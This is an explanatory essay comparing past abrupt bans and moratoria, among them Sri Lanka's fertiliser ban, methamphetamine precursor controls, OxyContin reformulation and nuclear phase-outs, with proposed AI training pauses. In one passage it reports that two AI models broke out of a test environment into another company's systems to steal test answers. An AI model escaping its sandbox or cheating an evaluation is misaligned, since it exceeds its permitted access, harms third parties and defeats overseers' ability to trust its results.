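# What abrupt technology bans teach about the risks of sudden AI pauses

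## Bans, moratoria and AI pauses: the terms and the proposals

Governments and scientists have often stopped a technology at short notice. The United States outlawed the trade in alcohol in 1920. In 2021 Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertiliser and China shut down Bitcoin mining. Several times since the 1970s biologists have paused a line of experiments, sometimes voluntarily and sometimes because a government stopped funding the work. Some of these halts worked as intended, but others caused damage that nobody had planned for.

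Researchers, campaigners and lately the heads of some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have proposed stopping or slowing the training of the most capable models. No government has yet ordered such a halt across the industry, so nobody can measure its effects. The nearest evidence comes from bans on other technologies, and how well it applies to AI depends on what a proposal would stop, for how long, and with how much warning.

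### Kinds of halt

A ban is a legal prohibition of an activity with no set end. The constitutional amendment behind American Prohibition, for example, had no expiry date, and the country needed a second amendment to repeal it. A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, whether it is voluntary, tied to funding or legally binding. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and related threats more dangerous, and it lifted the halt three years later. A moratorium can end on a set date or when conditions stated in advance, called exit criteria, are met.

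A phase-out ends an activity in steps, on a schedule known in advance. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, countries cut production of ozone-destroying chemicals over a period of years.

In ordinary speech, "pause" is a milder word for a moratorium. In the AI debate it usually means a training pause, which halts the training of AI models above a stated size or capability but leaves existing models in use. The best-known example is the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for in 2023, which would have left ChatGPT available to its users.

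Any of these is abrupt if it comes with less notice than the people affected need to adjust. A week may be plenty for a laboratory that can freeze its samples, while a year may be too little for a farmer who has to learn another way of fertilizing the soil.

Pacing is the newest term in the debate, and its meaning is the least settled. Here it means slowing the growth of AI capabilities by rule or agreement without stopping it. Some writers also count a temporary stop as pacing, so two people who both favour "pacing" may want different policies.

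### What training a frontier model takes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections each time the network makes an error. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly with further examples and partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They build the model into a product and release it only after post-training.

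The computing power that AI uses is called compute, and a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it performs, or FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, has computing power equal to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 1.1 gigawatts of electrical capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion.

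The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI expects it to stop growing at around nine months. Chips and methods improve so fast that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later. A six-month pause is therefore shorter than the longest run that makes economic sense.

Few companies can pay for work on this scale. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI, so many capable chips are outside the few firms that a training pause would target.

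### What a halt could stop

A pause could target large training runs, which are long, expensive and comparatively easy to define. A government could forbid runs above some size, or set a compute cap, which limits the compute a developer may use for a run or for AI research as a whole. But large runs are a small part of the work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took about 23% and 12%. The estimates cover only three companies, have wide error margins and measure spending rather than computing operations. Still, final runs took a minority of the spending at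 all three companies, which differ greatly in size. The estimates also count post-training as part of the final run, so the share for pre-training alone is even smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more compute at the time of use. Developers could continue both under a halt to giant pre-training runs.

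A halt to all capabilities research would close that gap, but its boundary would be much vaguer. Many experiments improve both a model's safety and its abilities, and the company running them knows far more about their purpose than any regulator does.

Release is easier to stop, and the US government has done it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Such a measure keeps a model from the public while its developer goes on using it and training the next one, so it leaves in place some of the danger that arises inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging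 Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. One was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The last possible target is the supply of chips, which the United States already restricts by limiting exports of advanced chips to China. Cutting supply leaves installed chips running, so it has little effect on the first day. The effect grows with time. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so a developer without new chips soon has a small share of total computing power.

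### From the 2023 letter to the debate of autumn 2026

The first proposal to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors"; if the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies before. A footnote listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that give a germ new abilities) and eugenics, but did not describe how any of those halts went.

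More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected executives to stop, and that a "race to the bottom" had kept them from doing so. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. This proposal is a moratorium with no set end date, although the text calls it a "prohibition", because it would be lifted once both conditions were met.

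GPT-4 also shows how quickly a threshold becomes outdated. It took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by the end of 2025, a single Microsoft site could do 23 runs of that size every month.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have signed, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It says that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that fear of rivals will keep any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing down together. Its only request is that the US government support an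 international effort to build those tools.

This is much less than the 2023 letter called for. The employees asked for the means to pause, but did not ask anyone to pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a pause has to be international and done well, because "a bad implementation can make things worse". The history of some other halts supports his warning.

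The Hugging Face breach, which had come to light a week earlier, changed the tone of the discussion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei published an essay the same month in favour of slowing down. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that other major developers backed it but policymakers were divided. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why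 are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

### Three positions

Amodei thinks the world should slow AI down but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because, in his view, authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and careful developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. By September 2026, when he wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he thought that researchers could learn plenty from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would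 take the time to make each model safe and outside evaluators would confirm that it was. He has since outlined legislation along these lines.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to pause before negotiating. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems set on racing regardless, Lifland says the United States should resume, as slowly as it can without losing. The group has also published a set of options for domestic measures, from a temporary pause to limits on risk.

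Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei comes from how long they think a slowdown must last. Lifland thinks it would take many years before anyone could be confident of controlling a superintelligent system. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so on this view a domestic slowdown cannot be enough, and the plan centres on a treaty. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, a leading country could slow down without a treaty by giving up some of its lead, though he also wants coordination with China.

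In spring 2023, John Villasenor replied to the six-month letter in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, arguing against any government moratorium. He thought a US moratorium would do more harm than good. It would delay benefits in medicine, education and legal services while other countries continued their work. No federal or state body had clear authority to impose it, and it would immediately be challenged in court. Regulators would struggle to decide which systems were too large. As the six months ran out, some people would demand an extension and others an end, and companies would be unable to plan. He also expected violations to be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, since data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many lawful uses.

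That last objection is now weaker for frontier training, which is more conspicuous than Villasenor allowed because a site that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide. It is stronger for a run of GPT-4's size, which now fits into a corner of an ordinary-looking data centre, so a rule that kept the 2023 threshold would be harder to enforce now than it was then. His point about other countries applies to runs of any size, and Amodei and Lifland spend the most effort on it.

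### How halts go wrong

Villasenor's worry about other countries concerns displacement, in which a ban shifts an activity instead of ending it. Displacement takes three forms. If a government bans a pesticide, farmers may spray a different chemical on the same insects. This is substitution, the use of another product or method for the same purpose. The manufacturer may also move production to a country that allows the pesticide, which is offshoring, or dealers may keep selling it secretly, which is concealment. Concealment usually takes the form of a black market, but it can also be a secret state programme.

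Different ways around a ban need different remedies. Better border controls don't stop people from switching to a legal substitute, and production can still move abroad if the definition of the banned product is widened. Concealment makes a ban look more effective than it is, because the official count misses hidden sales. Substitution can make even an accurate count misleading if the new chemical is as harmful as the old one.

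The leakage rate measures offshoring directly. It is the rise in an activity elsewhere that results from a ban, divided by the fall where the activity was banned. If production drops by 100 tonnes at home and rises by 60 tonnes abroad as a result, the leakage rate is 60%, and the ban has cut world production by 40 tonnes. At 100% the ban has only moved the activity, and above 100% it has increased the world total. In practice, it is hard to tell how much of the rise abroad the ban caused, since production there might have risen anyway.

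A halt can fail in other ways even if the halted activity doesn't move elsewhere. An abrupt halt can harm people by taking away something they depend on before they have a replacement. A halt can end too early, because its downsides are immediate and its benefits come later, or because the government that ordered it loses its resolve. It can also continue long after the reason for it has gone. People disagree sharply about how likely that is for AI. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of a very long stop low because nobody is going to forget about a technology this useful.

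A rebound can follow even a halt that ends on time, because other activities continue during the halt. Manufacturers keep making chips, and researchers keep finding better methods. These unused resources are called an overhang, and they allow a sudden jump when the halt ends. A pause on training that did not restrict chip production would add to the overhang every month.

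## What suddenness adds: Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban and the problem of notice

A halt is abrupt for people when their notice is shorter than their adjustment time. Notice is the time between the day they learn of a rule and the day it applies to them. Adjustment time is how long they need to find a replacement or wind down without serious loss. The same rule can therefore be abrupt for a farmer but not for a wholesaler, who may need less time to adjust.

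In principle, we can separate the harm done by a ban's suddenness from the harm done by its aim. If the same ban came with as much notice as anyone could use, the remaining harm would come from its aim, because people would still lose something useful that preparation couldn't bring back. The rest of the harm from a sudden ban comes from its suddenness. Nobody can observe both versions of one ban, so critics of a failed ban can easily blame its speed for damage that a slower one would also have done. People usually treat Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban as a lesson about haste, but the measurements support only part of that.

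### Two weeks' notice in a currency crisis

On 22 April 2021, President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced that Sri Lanka would stop importing chemical fertilisers and pesticides. The ban became law on 6 May, with immediate effect. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) recounts that farmers had expected a much slower change. A 2007 national policy had proposed a gradual reduction, and as late as September 2020 the agriculture minister was planning to raise the use of organic fertiliser by up to 30% over three years.

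The official reason for the ban was health, above all a chronic kidney disease of unknown cause in the north-central farming region. Drechsel and colleagues, from a research institute in the CGIAR agricultural network, reviewed the evidence and found that studies with control groups had not shown agrochemicals to be the cause. The more pressing reason was a shortage of foreign currency. The pandemic had stopped tourism, which brought in much of it, and the government had been banning other imports since March 2020. Fertiliser imports are usually estimated to have cost about $400 million a year, although S&P Global (2022) puts the 2020 figure at only $259 million.

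The government began to back down within three months. On 3 August the finance minister replaced the ban with an import licensing scheme after farmers reported failing vegetable crops, according to Eastern Eye's *Sri Lanka lifts fertiliser import ban after outcry*. The agriculture ministry then said that the policy had not changed and that urea, which both rice and tea growers relied on, would stay banned, as Prothom Alo's *Sri Lanka walks back fertiliser ban over political fallout fears* reported. In October the authorities relaxed the restrictions for tea. On 21 November, with farmers about to protest in the capital, the ministry dropped the whole ban, according to AFP's *Sri Lanka ends farm chemical ban* (2021). A gazette notice made this official three days later.

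Fertiliser remained scarce after the government lifted the ban. Counterpoint's *Government pulls back from the ban on chemical fertilizer* (2021) cited an academic who expected shipments to take at least three months, by which time most of the main rice season, from September to March, would be over. Importers also lacked the currency to back their orders, and world prices were at record levels. Supplies improved only slowly in 2023, after the International Monetary Fund approved a $3 billion loan. Some of that delay would have happened even without the ban, because importers could not pay for enough fertiliser.

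### Measuring the damage

The most careful measurements come from *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023). The economists used customs records of Sri Lanka's imports and exports from 2017 to 2022, and searched the government gazettes by hand to find out which products were banned in which months. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in imports of products that stayed legal from the change in imports of banned products, to remove the effect of any slump that hit both groups equally. By this measure, imports of the banned fertilisers had fallen by more than 99% four months after the ban began.

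The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban. The economists tested this assumption on data from the months before the ban. The value of imports failed the test when they compared banned fertilisers with all other products, but passed when they compared banned fertilisers only with other fertilisers. The second comparison also showed a very large fall. The failed test hardly matters for a collapse as large as 99%.

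The ban's effect on rice was harder to measure because the whole country was covered, leaving no region for comparison. The economists and their colleagues identified rice fields in satellite images and measured how green they were. They then converted greenness into kilograms per hectare, using a statistical model fitted to official district figures and weather data. Yields in the main season of 2021–22 were about 32% below the average of the previous nine years, although farmers had planted the same area. Official statistics show a fall of 36%. A later paper, *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026), estimates the fall at about 25% after allowing for weather.

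A comparison with earlier years also includes the effects of anything else that changed that season, such as the ban on pesticides. Drechsel and colleagues cite a survey of 483 farmers in which between 73% and 81% had more insects, disease and weeds in their fields. The pesticide ban therefore caused part of the rice loss, but nobody has worked out how much.

To estimate the ban's effect on exports, Ghose and colleagues ranked firms by how much fertiliser their crops needed. Within a year, exports by the quarter of firms most dependent on fertiliser had fallen by 33% relative to the rest. The other firms had lost fertiliser too, so the true fall was probably larger. But this comparison also failed the test of whether the two groups' exports moved in parallel before the ban, and the effect here is small enough for that failure to matter.

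### Why the modelled losses were smaller

These comparisons don't measure the loss to the country as a whole, so the economists built a model of Sri Lanka's 25 districts, in which farmers and workers produce crops and manufactured goods and trade them with each other and the rest of the world. In the 2023 version, the ban reduced welfare as much as a 1.5% cut in income would. Crop losses ranged from 1.3% for groundnuts to 14.3% for potatoes. The modelled loss for rice was 7.9%, only a quarter of the loss in the fields.

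Most of this gap arises because the model represents the ban as a rise in the cost of importing fertiliser rather than a cut-off in supply. The economists raised that cost until the price of fertiliser matched the average in the customs records, which rose from $0.31 to $0.58 a kilogram between 2019 and 2022, adjusted for inflation. At that price, farmers in the model buy about half as much as before. But the customs records contain prices only for shipments that arrived, so they omit farmers who could find no fertiliser at any price.

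A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In the model, if land and labour stay the same, a crop's output is proportional to F^γ, where F is the quantity of fertiliser and γ is fertiliser's share of the cost of growing the crop. For rice γ is 0.086:

- If F falls by half, output falls by about 6%, since 0.5^0.086 ≈ 0.94. The full model, in which labour and land also shift, gives 7.9%.
- If F falls by 99%, output falls by about 33%, since 0.01^0.086 ≈ 0.67.

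The second figure is almost exactly the loss that the satellites recorded. But this model compares two settled economies, one with fertiliser and one with less, so the gap between 7.9% and 32% doesn't measure the effect of suddenness. If farmers' use of fertiliser fell nearly as far as imports did, scarcity alone could explain all of the loss. Farmers had some stocks left, so use probably fell by less, and bad timing and a lack of pesticides could explain some of the loss. In another survey that Drechsel and colleagues cite, 54% of rice farmers blamed their losses on too little fertiliser and 40% on not having it at the right time.

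The economists have since changed the model, and their estimate of the loss has grown. The World Bank's edition of *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* estimates a loss of 4.35% of income, and *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026) estimates 7.3%. The newest version assumes that imports stop completely, which reduces fertiliser use by 96.5%. When the economists only halve the supply in that version, the loss is 1.3% or 1.7%, depending on the method, which is close to the original 1.5%. The estimates therefore differ mainly because they assume cuts of different sizes. They also imply that removing the second half of a country's fertiliser reduces income by three to five times as much as removing the first.

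Losses vary widely around the average. In the newest model, workers who can quickly leave farming for other jobs lose 0.7% of their income, while farmers lose 19.5% and workers on tea estates, whose housing comes with the job, lose 16.6%.

The ban may not even have saved foreign currency. In the newest model, Sri Lanka saves $1.25 billion on imports and loses $596 million in farm exports, which leaves about half the saving. But the two published figures for what the country actually spent on those imports are only $400 million and $259 million, and the lost exports are larger than either. The government also had to import 800,000 tons of rice and animal feed, which cost more than a normal year's fertiliser.

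### What more notice would have bought

Drechsel and colleagues calculated how much nitrogen, the nutrient that rice needs most, Sri Lanka could have obtained from organic sources, both immediately and with several years to prepare. Their first scenario takes the situation of 2021 and assumes that rice farmers receive all the available compost, straw and collectable manure. The second is a stepwise transition to 2025, with new trucks and compost plants, in which the country composts 80% to 90% of its biodegradable waste and collects 95% of the sludge from its septic tanks. Neither scenario produces enough nitrogen for rice, let alone for tea, coconut and rubber as well. The calculation also favours the policy by treating organic nitrogen as equal to chemical nitrogen, which crops can take up faster.

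Based on the costs in the study, rice would have been short of about 54,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year in the first scenario and 32,000 in the second. Four more years and a great deal of investment would have closed about two-fifths of the gap. Filling the rest with the seaweed fertiliser the government tried to buy from China would have cost about $159 million a year, while urea for the entire rice crop had cost about $114 million. Bhutan began a similar transition in 2002, when over 80% of its farms already worked without agrochemicals, and had not completed it nearly 20 years later.

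The ban's aim therefore caused most of the harvest loss, and more notice alone would not have saved the policy. But the haste did add to the harm. The head of Sri Lanka's organic farming movement said that soil needs two to three seasons, or at least a year, to build up the right microbes, but farmers had two weeks. Of the farmers who started making compost, 95% could not produce the recommended minimum. Some suppliers sold mud from reservoirs as fertiliser, and the authorities rejected a 99,000-ton order from China over microbial safety.

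The worse effect of haste may have been that the country learned of its mistake from a failed national harvest. A gradual transition would have run short of nitrogen too, but only on part of the land and early enough for the government to stop. The government might also have learned where the policy could work. Drechsel and colleagues think coconut growers had the best chance of going fully organic, because their farms are close to the cities that produce the waste.

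### How notice can backfire

Notice also gives time to people who want to defeat a rule. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn described this problem for fossil fuels in 2008 and called it the green paradox. Suppose the owner of an oil well can earn $50 on a barrel today or $53 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, today's $50 would grow to $52.50, so the owner waits. If the government then announces a climate policy that will cut next year's profit to $45, the owner sells now. When many owners do the same, the price of oil falls, people burn more of it, and emissions rise before the policy starts.

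Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) tested the idea on a United States law that limited sulphur dioxide from coal power stations. Congress passed it in 1990 and it took effect in 1995, so coal producers had years of warning. Coal prices fell in the meantime, and power stations may have burned somewhat more coal, but the researchers found no increase in the use of high-sulphur coal. Market conditions and other regulations had limited power stations' freedom to act on the incentive to burn more of it before the law took effect.

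Buyers of AI chips had more freedom. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia began selling Chinese customers a slower model, the A800, that stayed within the limits. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $1 billion worth of A800s for delivery that year and $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024, partly because they feared new controls. The controls that came in October covered the A800 and were due to take effect after 30 days, but within a week officials told Nvidia to apply them at once.

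A year later, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, again ahead of expected restrictions, which followed in December 2024. Demand for AI hardware was growing very fast, so the companies would have bought much of this anyway. But chips work for years, so each one that arrives before a deadline weakens the rule long afterwards, even without smuggling.

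### Zero, three and twelve months' notice of a training pause

Unlike oil and chips, computing time can't be stored. Before a training pause, developers would stockpile finished models instead, and how many they could finish would depend on how much notice they had. Suppose a government decides on a six-month pause for training runs above a certain size. Developer A is four months into a six-month run, and Developer B plans to start one of the same length next month.

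| Notice | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops with two months left | Does not start |
| Three months | Finishes with a month to spare | Finishes only by starting now with at least twice the chips |
| Twelve months | Finishes, and can complete another run | Can complete two runs |

If a pause comes without notice, developers cannot rush to finish training before it starts. Adjusting is also fairly easy for them. A developer can save a half-trained model and continue after the pause, which a farmer cannot do with a crop in the ground. In the meantime, the chips can serve customers or run smaller experiments, and customers can keep using existing models. The losses fall on investors and suppliers who were counting on the next model. The government might be the least prepared, because it would need inspectors from the first day.

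Three months' notice would let the government hire some of those inspectors, but it would also let A finish. B could rush to finish too if it had chips to move from other work. Large developers have such chips, because final runs use only a minority of their research compute, but a rush would take them from other research, including safety research. Small companies have no such reserve, so the notice would favour the largest firms. If the rule counts post-training as training, developers will also hurry through the stage in which they correct a model's behaviour.

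Twelve months is longer than any training run that makes economic sense, so every developer with enough chips could start and finish a new model. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow about 2.5 times over the year (2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5), so the last runs before the deadline could be much larger than the first. Customers, lenders and regulators would have time to prepare, but so would anyone planning a lawsuit. Not all of this training would be a rush to beat the deadline, because B already planned to train a model. The harm from notice is the training that the deadline adds to existing plans, plus the year's delay before the pause restrains anyone.

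Notice is most useful when it is long enough for people to adjust but too short for them to finish what the halt is supposed to prevent. Sri Lanka's farmers needed years to adjust. If they had used a longer warning to stock up, the extra fertiliser would have protected a harvest or two but used up foreign currency that the government wanted to save. In a short training pause, developers could stop safely within days or weeks but would need months to complete a new run, so a few weeks' notice would do little damage, while a year's notice could defeat the purpose. This holds only if existing models stay available, because hospitals and companies that had built them into their work might need as long to adjust to losing them as the farmers did to losing fertiliser.

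Even then, giving no notice has a drawback, because officials have to write the rule in secret. According to the head of the organic movement, Rajapaksa's advisers on the fertiliser ban knew nothing about organic farming. Agricultural scientists could have told them before the announcement that the country did not have enough compost. A government planning a surprise training pause would likewise be unable to ask most of the people who know which runs can be stopped safely.

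## Substitution: when a ban shifts activity to another method

Sri Lanka's farmers lost much of their harvest because they had almost nothing to use in place of chemical fertiliser. In other halts, people found a replacement within months, and the outcome depended on how harmful the replacement was. People look for a substitute if they still want what the banned activity gave them. They find one quickly if another method costs little more and works with their existing skills and equipment.

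A ban's net effect depends on s, the share of the banned activity that moves to a substitute, and h, the harm of the substitute relative to the original. For every unit of harm the ban removes, substitution adds s × h, so the ban reduces total harm only if s × h is less than 1. If half the activity moves to something equally harmful, the ban keeps half its benefit. If half moves to something three times as harmful, s × h is 1.5 and the ban increases total harm.

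A government may also want complete substitution. The Montreal Protocol worked because manufacturers found other chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to phase them down too.

### Methamphetamine: a new ingredient within months

Illegal laboratories in the United States made methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, the active ingredients of common cold medicines. Only a handful of factories worldwide produced these chemicals, so officials tried to cut off the supply. A 1988 law regulated bulk ephedrine but exempted tablets, so methamphetamine producers bought those instead. In August 1995, a second law extended regulation to tablets whose only active ingredient was ephedrine, and the authorities shut down major suppliers that year.

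*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured what followed in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among arrestees by 55%, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests returned close to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

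Nationally, the price of methamphetamine took about six months to recover. *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care* (Cunningham and Finlay, 2012) suggests that Californian producers adapted faster. The 1995 law did not cover pseudoephedrine tablets. In 1994, 79% of the laboratories that police seized used ephedrine as their source material, and 2% used pseudoephedrine. By 1996, almost half used mainly pseudoephedrine. Over the next year, pseudoephedrine imports grew by 27%, while sales of cold medicines grew by 4%.

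When Congress regulated pseudoephedrine, it exempted blister packs, so methamphetamine producers turned to those. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, describe how each federal control from 1988 to 2000 drove producers to a source that was still unregulated. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of the cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine. The number of laboratories fell by 36%, but the economists found no change in consumption, probably because more of the drug came in from elsewhere.

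Producers had reason to keep looking because their customers kept buying. *Identifying Demand Responses to Illegal Drug Supply Interdictions* (Cunningham and Finlay, 2016) estimates that a 10% rise in price reduced hospital and treatment admissions by only 1% to 3%. It also finds some evidence that users switched to cocaine.

The 1995 evidence mostly compares conditions before and after, so it is weak evidence of how long the effect lasted. The evidence for the initial price jump is stronger, because heroin and cocaine prices did not rise at the same time. Studies of other ingredient controls are less convincing. In *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, Giommoni (2024) reviewed twelve studies by another team and criticized them for neglecting other explanations and for finding that similar controls had very different effects.

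After ephedrine was restricted, methamphetamine producers switched to pseudoephedrine, which makes the same drug and so does the same harm. The share of production that had shifted rose towards 100% over about eighteen months. Until then, fewer people were in hospital, which is a real benefit. A halt meant to last only three or four months might have ended before producers had adapted.

### OxyContin: a worse substitute

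The OxyContin case involved a change in supply rather than a ban. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller whose tablets release an opioid over 12 hours, but users could crush them to get the whole dose at once. In April 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one. The drug remained available to patients, but people who misused it lost the most potent way of doing so.

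Self-reported misuse fell by about 40% over four years. Heroin deaths had been roughly constant for a decade, but rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people between 2010 and 2014. To test whether one change caused the other, *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before 2010, the two groups had nearly identical levels and trends of heroin deaths. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been highest. For every percentage point by which the new tablet reduced misuse, heroin killed 3.1 more people per 100,000. The paper estimates that the new tablet may explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths up to 2013. It found no net effect on total overdose deaths, so s × h was about 1.

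It was about 1 even though most users probably did not switch to heroin. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had switched to other drugs, and 70% of those chose heroin, which is fewer than one in four of the whole group. The sample is small and came from people in treatment, but it shows how a minority of users can cancel the benefit of a measure by switching to a substitute that is dangerous enough.

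Some researchers doubt that the new tablet was the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues answer that the earlier rise cannot explain such a sharp break in 2010. They also found that general painkiller misuse did not predict where heroin deaths would rise, although it should have if a wider crackdown on opioids were responsible. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new tablet might still do good later, if fewer people started misusing opioids. The longer-term evidence is discouraging so far. In *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) found that over more years the change had stimulated the growth of illegal drug markets.

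### Nuclear power: coal in Germany, cold homes in Japan

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations and a machine-learning model to estimate how each station would have run without the closures. Most of the replacement electricity came from coal and imports. Their 2019 draft put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from about 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. The published 2022 version gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion. They estimate that either figure is much larger than the expected cost of the accidents and waste that Germany avoided.

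That comparison requires the probability of a severe accident, which no one can estimate well because such accidents are so rare. Epidemiologists can calculate how many people coal smoke kills each year, but the benefit of closing a reactor is nearly always invisible. Someone who thinks the experts underestimate the worst case can accept all the measurements and still defend the closures. The same difficulty will arise with any halt meant to prevent a catastrophe.

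In Japan, the substitute for nuclear power did harm by raising electricity prices. By May 2012 none of the country's reactors was running, and utilities were importing expensive fossil fuels instead. Prices rose by up to 38% in some regions and much less in others, depending on how much nuclear power each had used. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared these regions in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. Higher prices probably did not cause all of these deaths, since the government was also urging people to save electricity.

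### Ethereum: the same chips, another currency

The closest precedent in computing is a halt that an industry imposed on itself. In most cryptocurrencies, "miners" run computers that guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to solve it earns new coins. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced this method with one that uses about 99.95% less energy. Its miners immediately had no use for their large stock of graphics chips.

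George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, adjusted hourly US electricity use for weather, season and day of the week, then looked for a sudden drop at the time of Ethereum's switch. They found a drop of between 6.8 and 16.6 gigawatts, depending on how many days around the switch they included. Both figures look too high, because the Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute had estimated that Ethereum used about 23 terawatt-hours a year worldwide, an average of only 2.6 gigawatts. Demand for air conditioning also falls in mid-September, and the weather controls may not have fully removed that effect.

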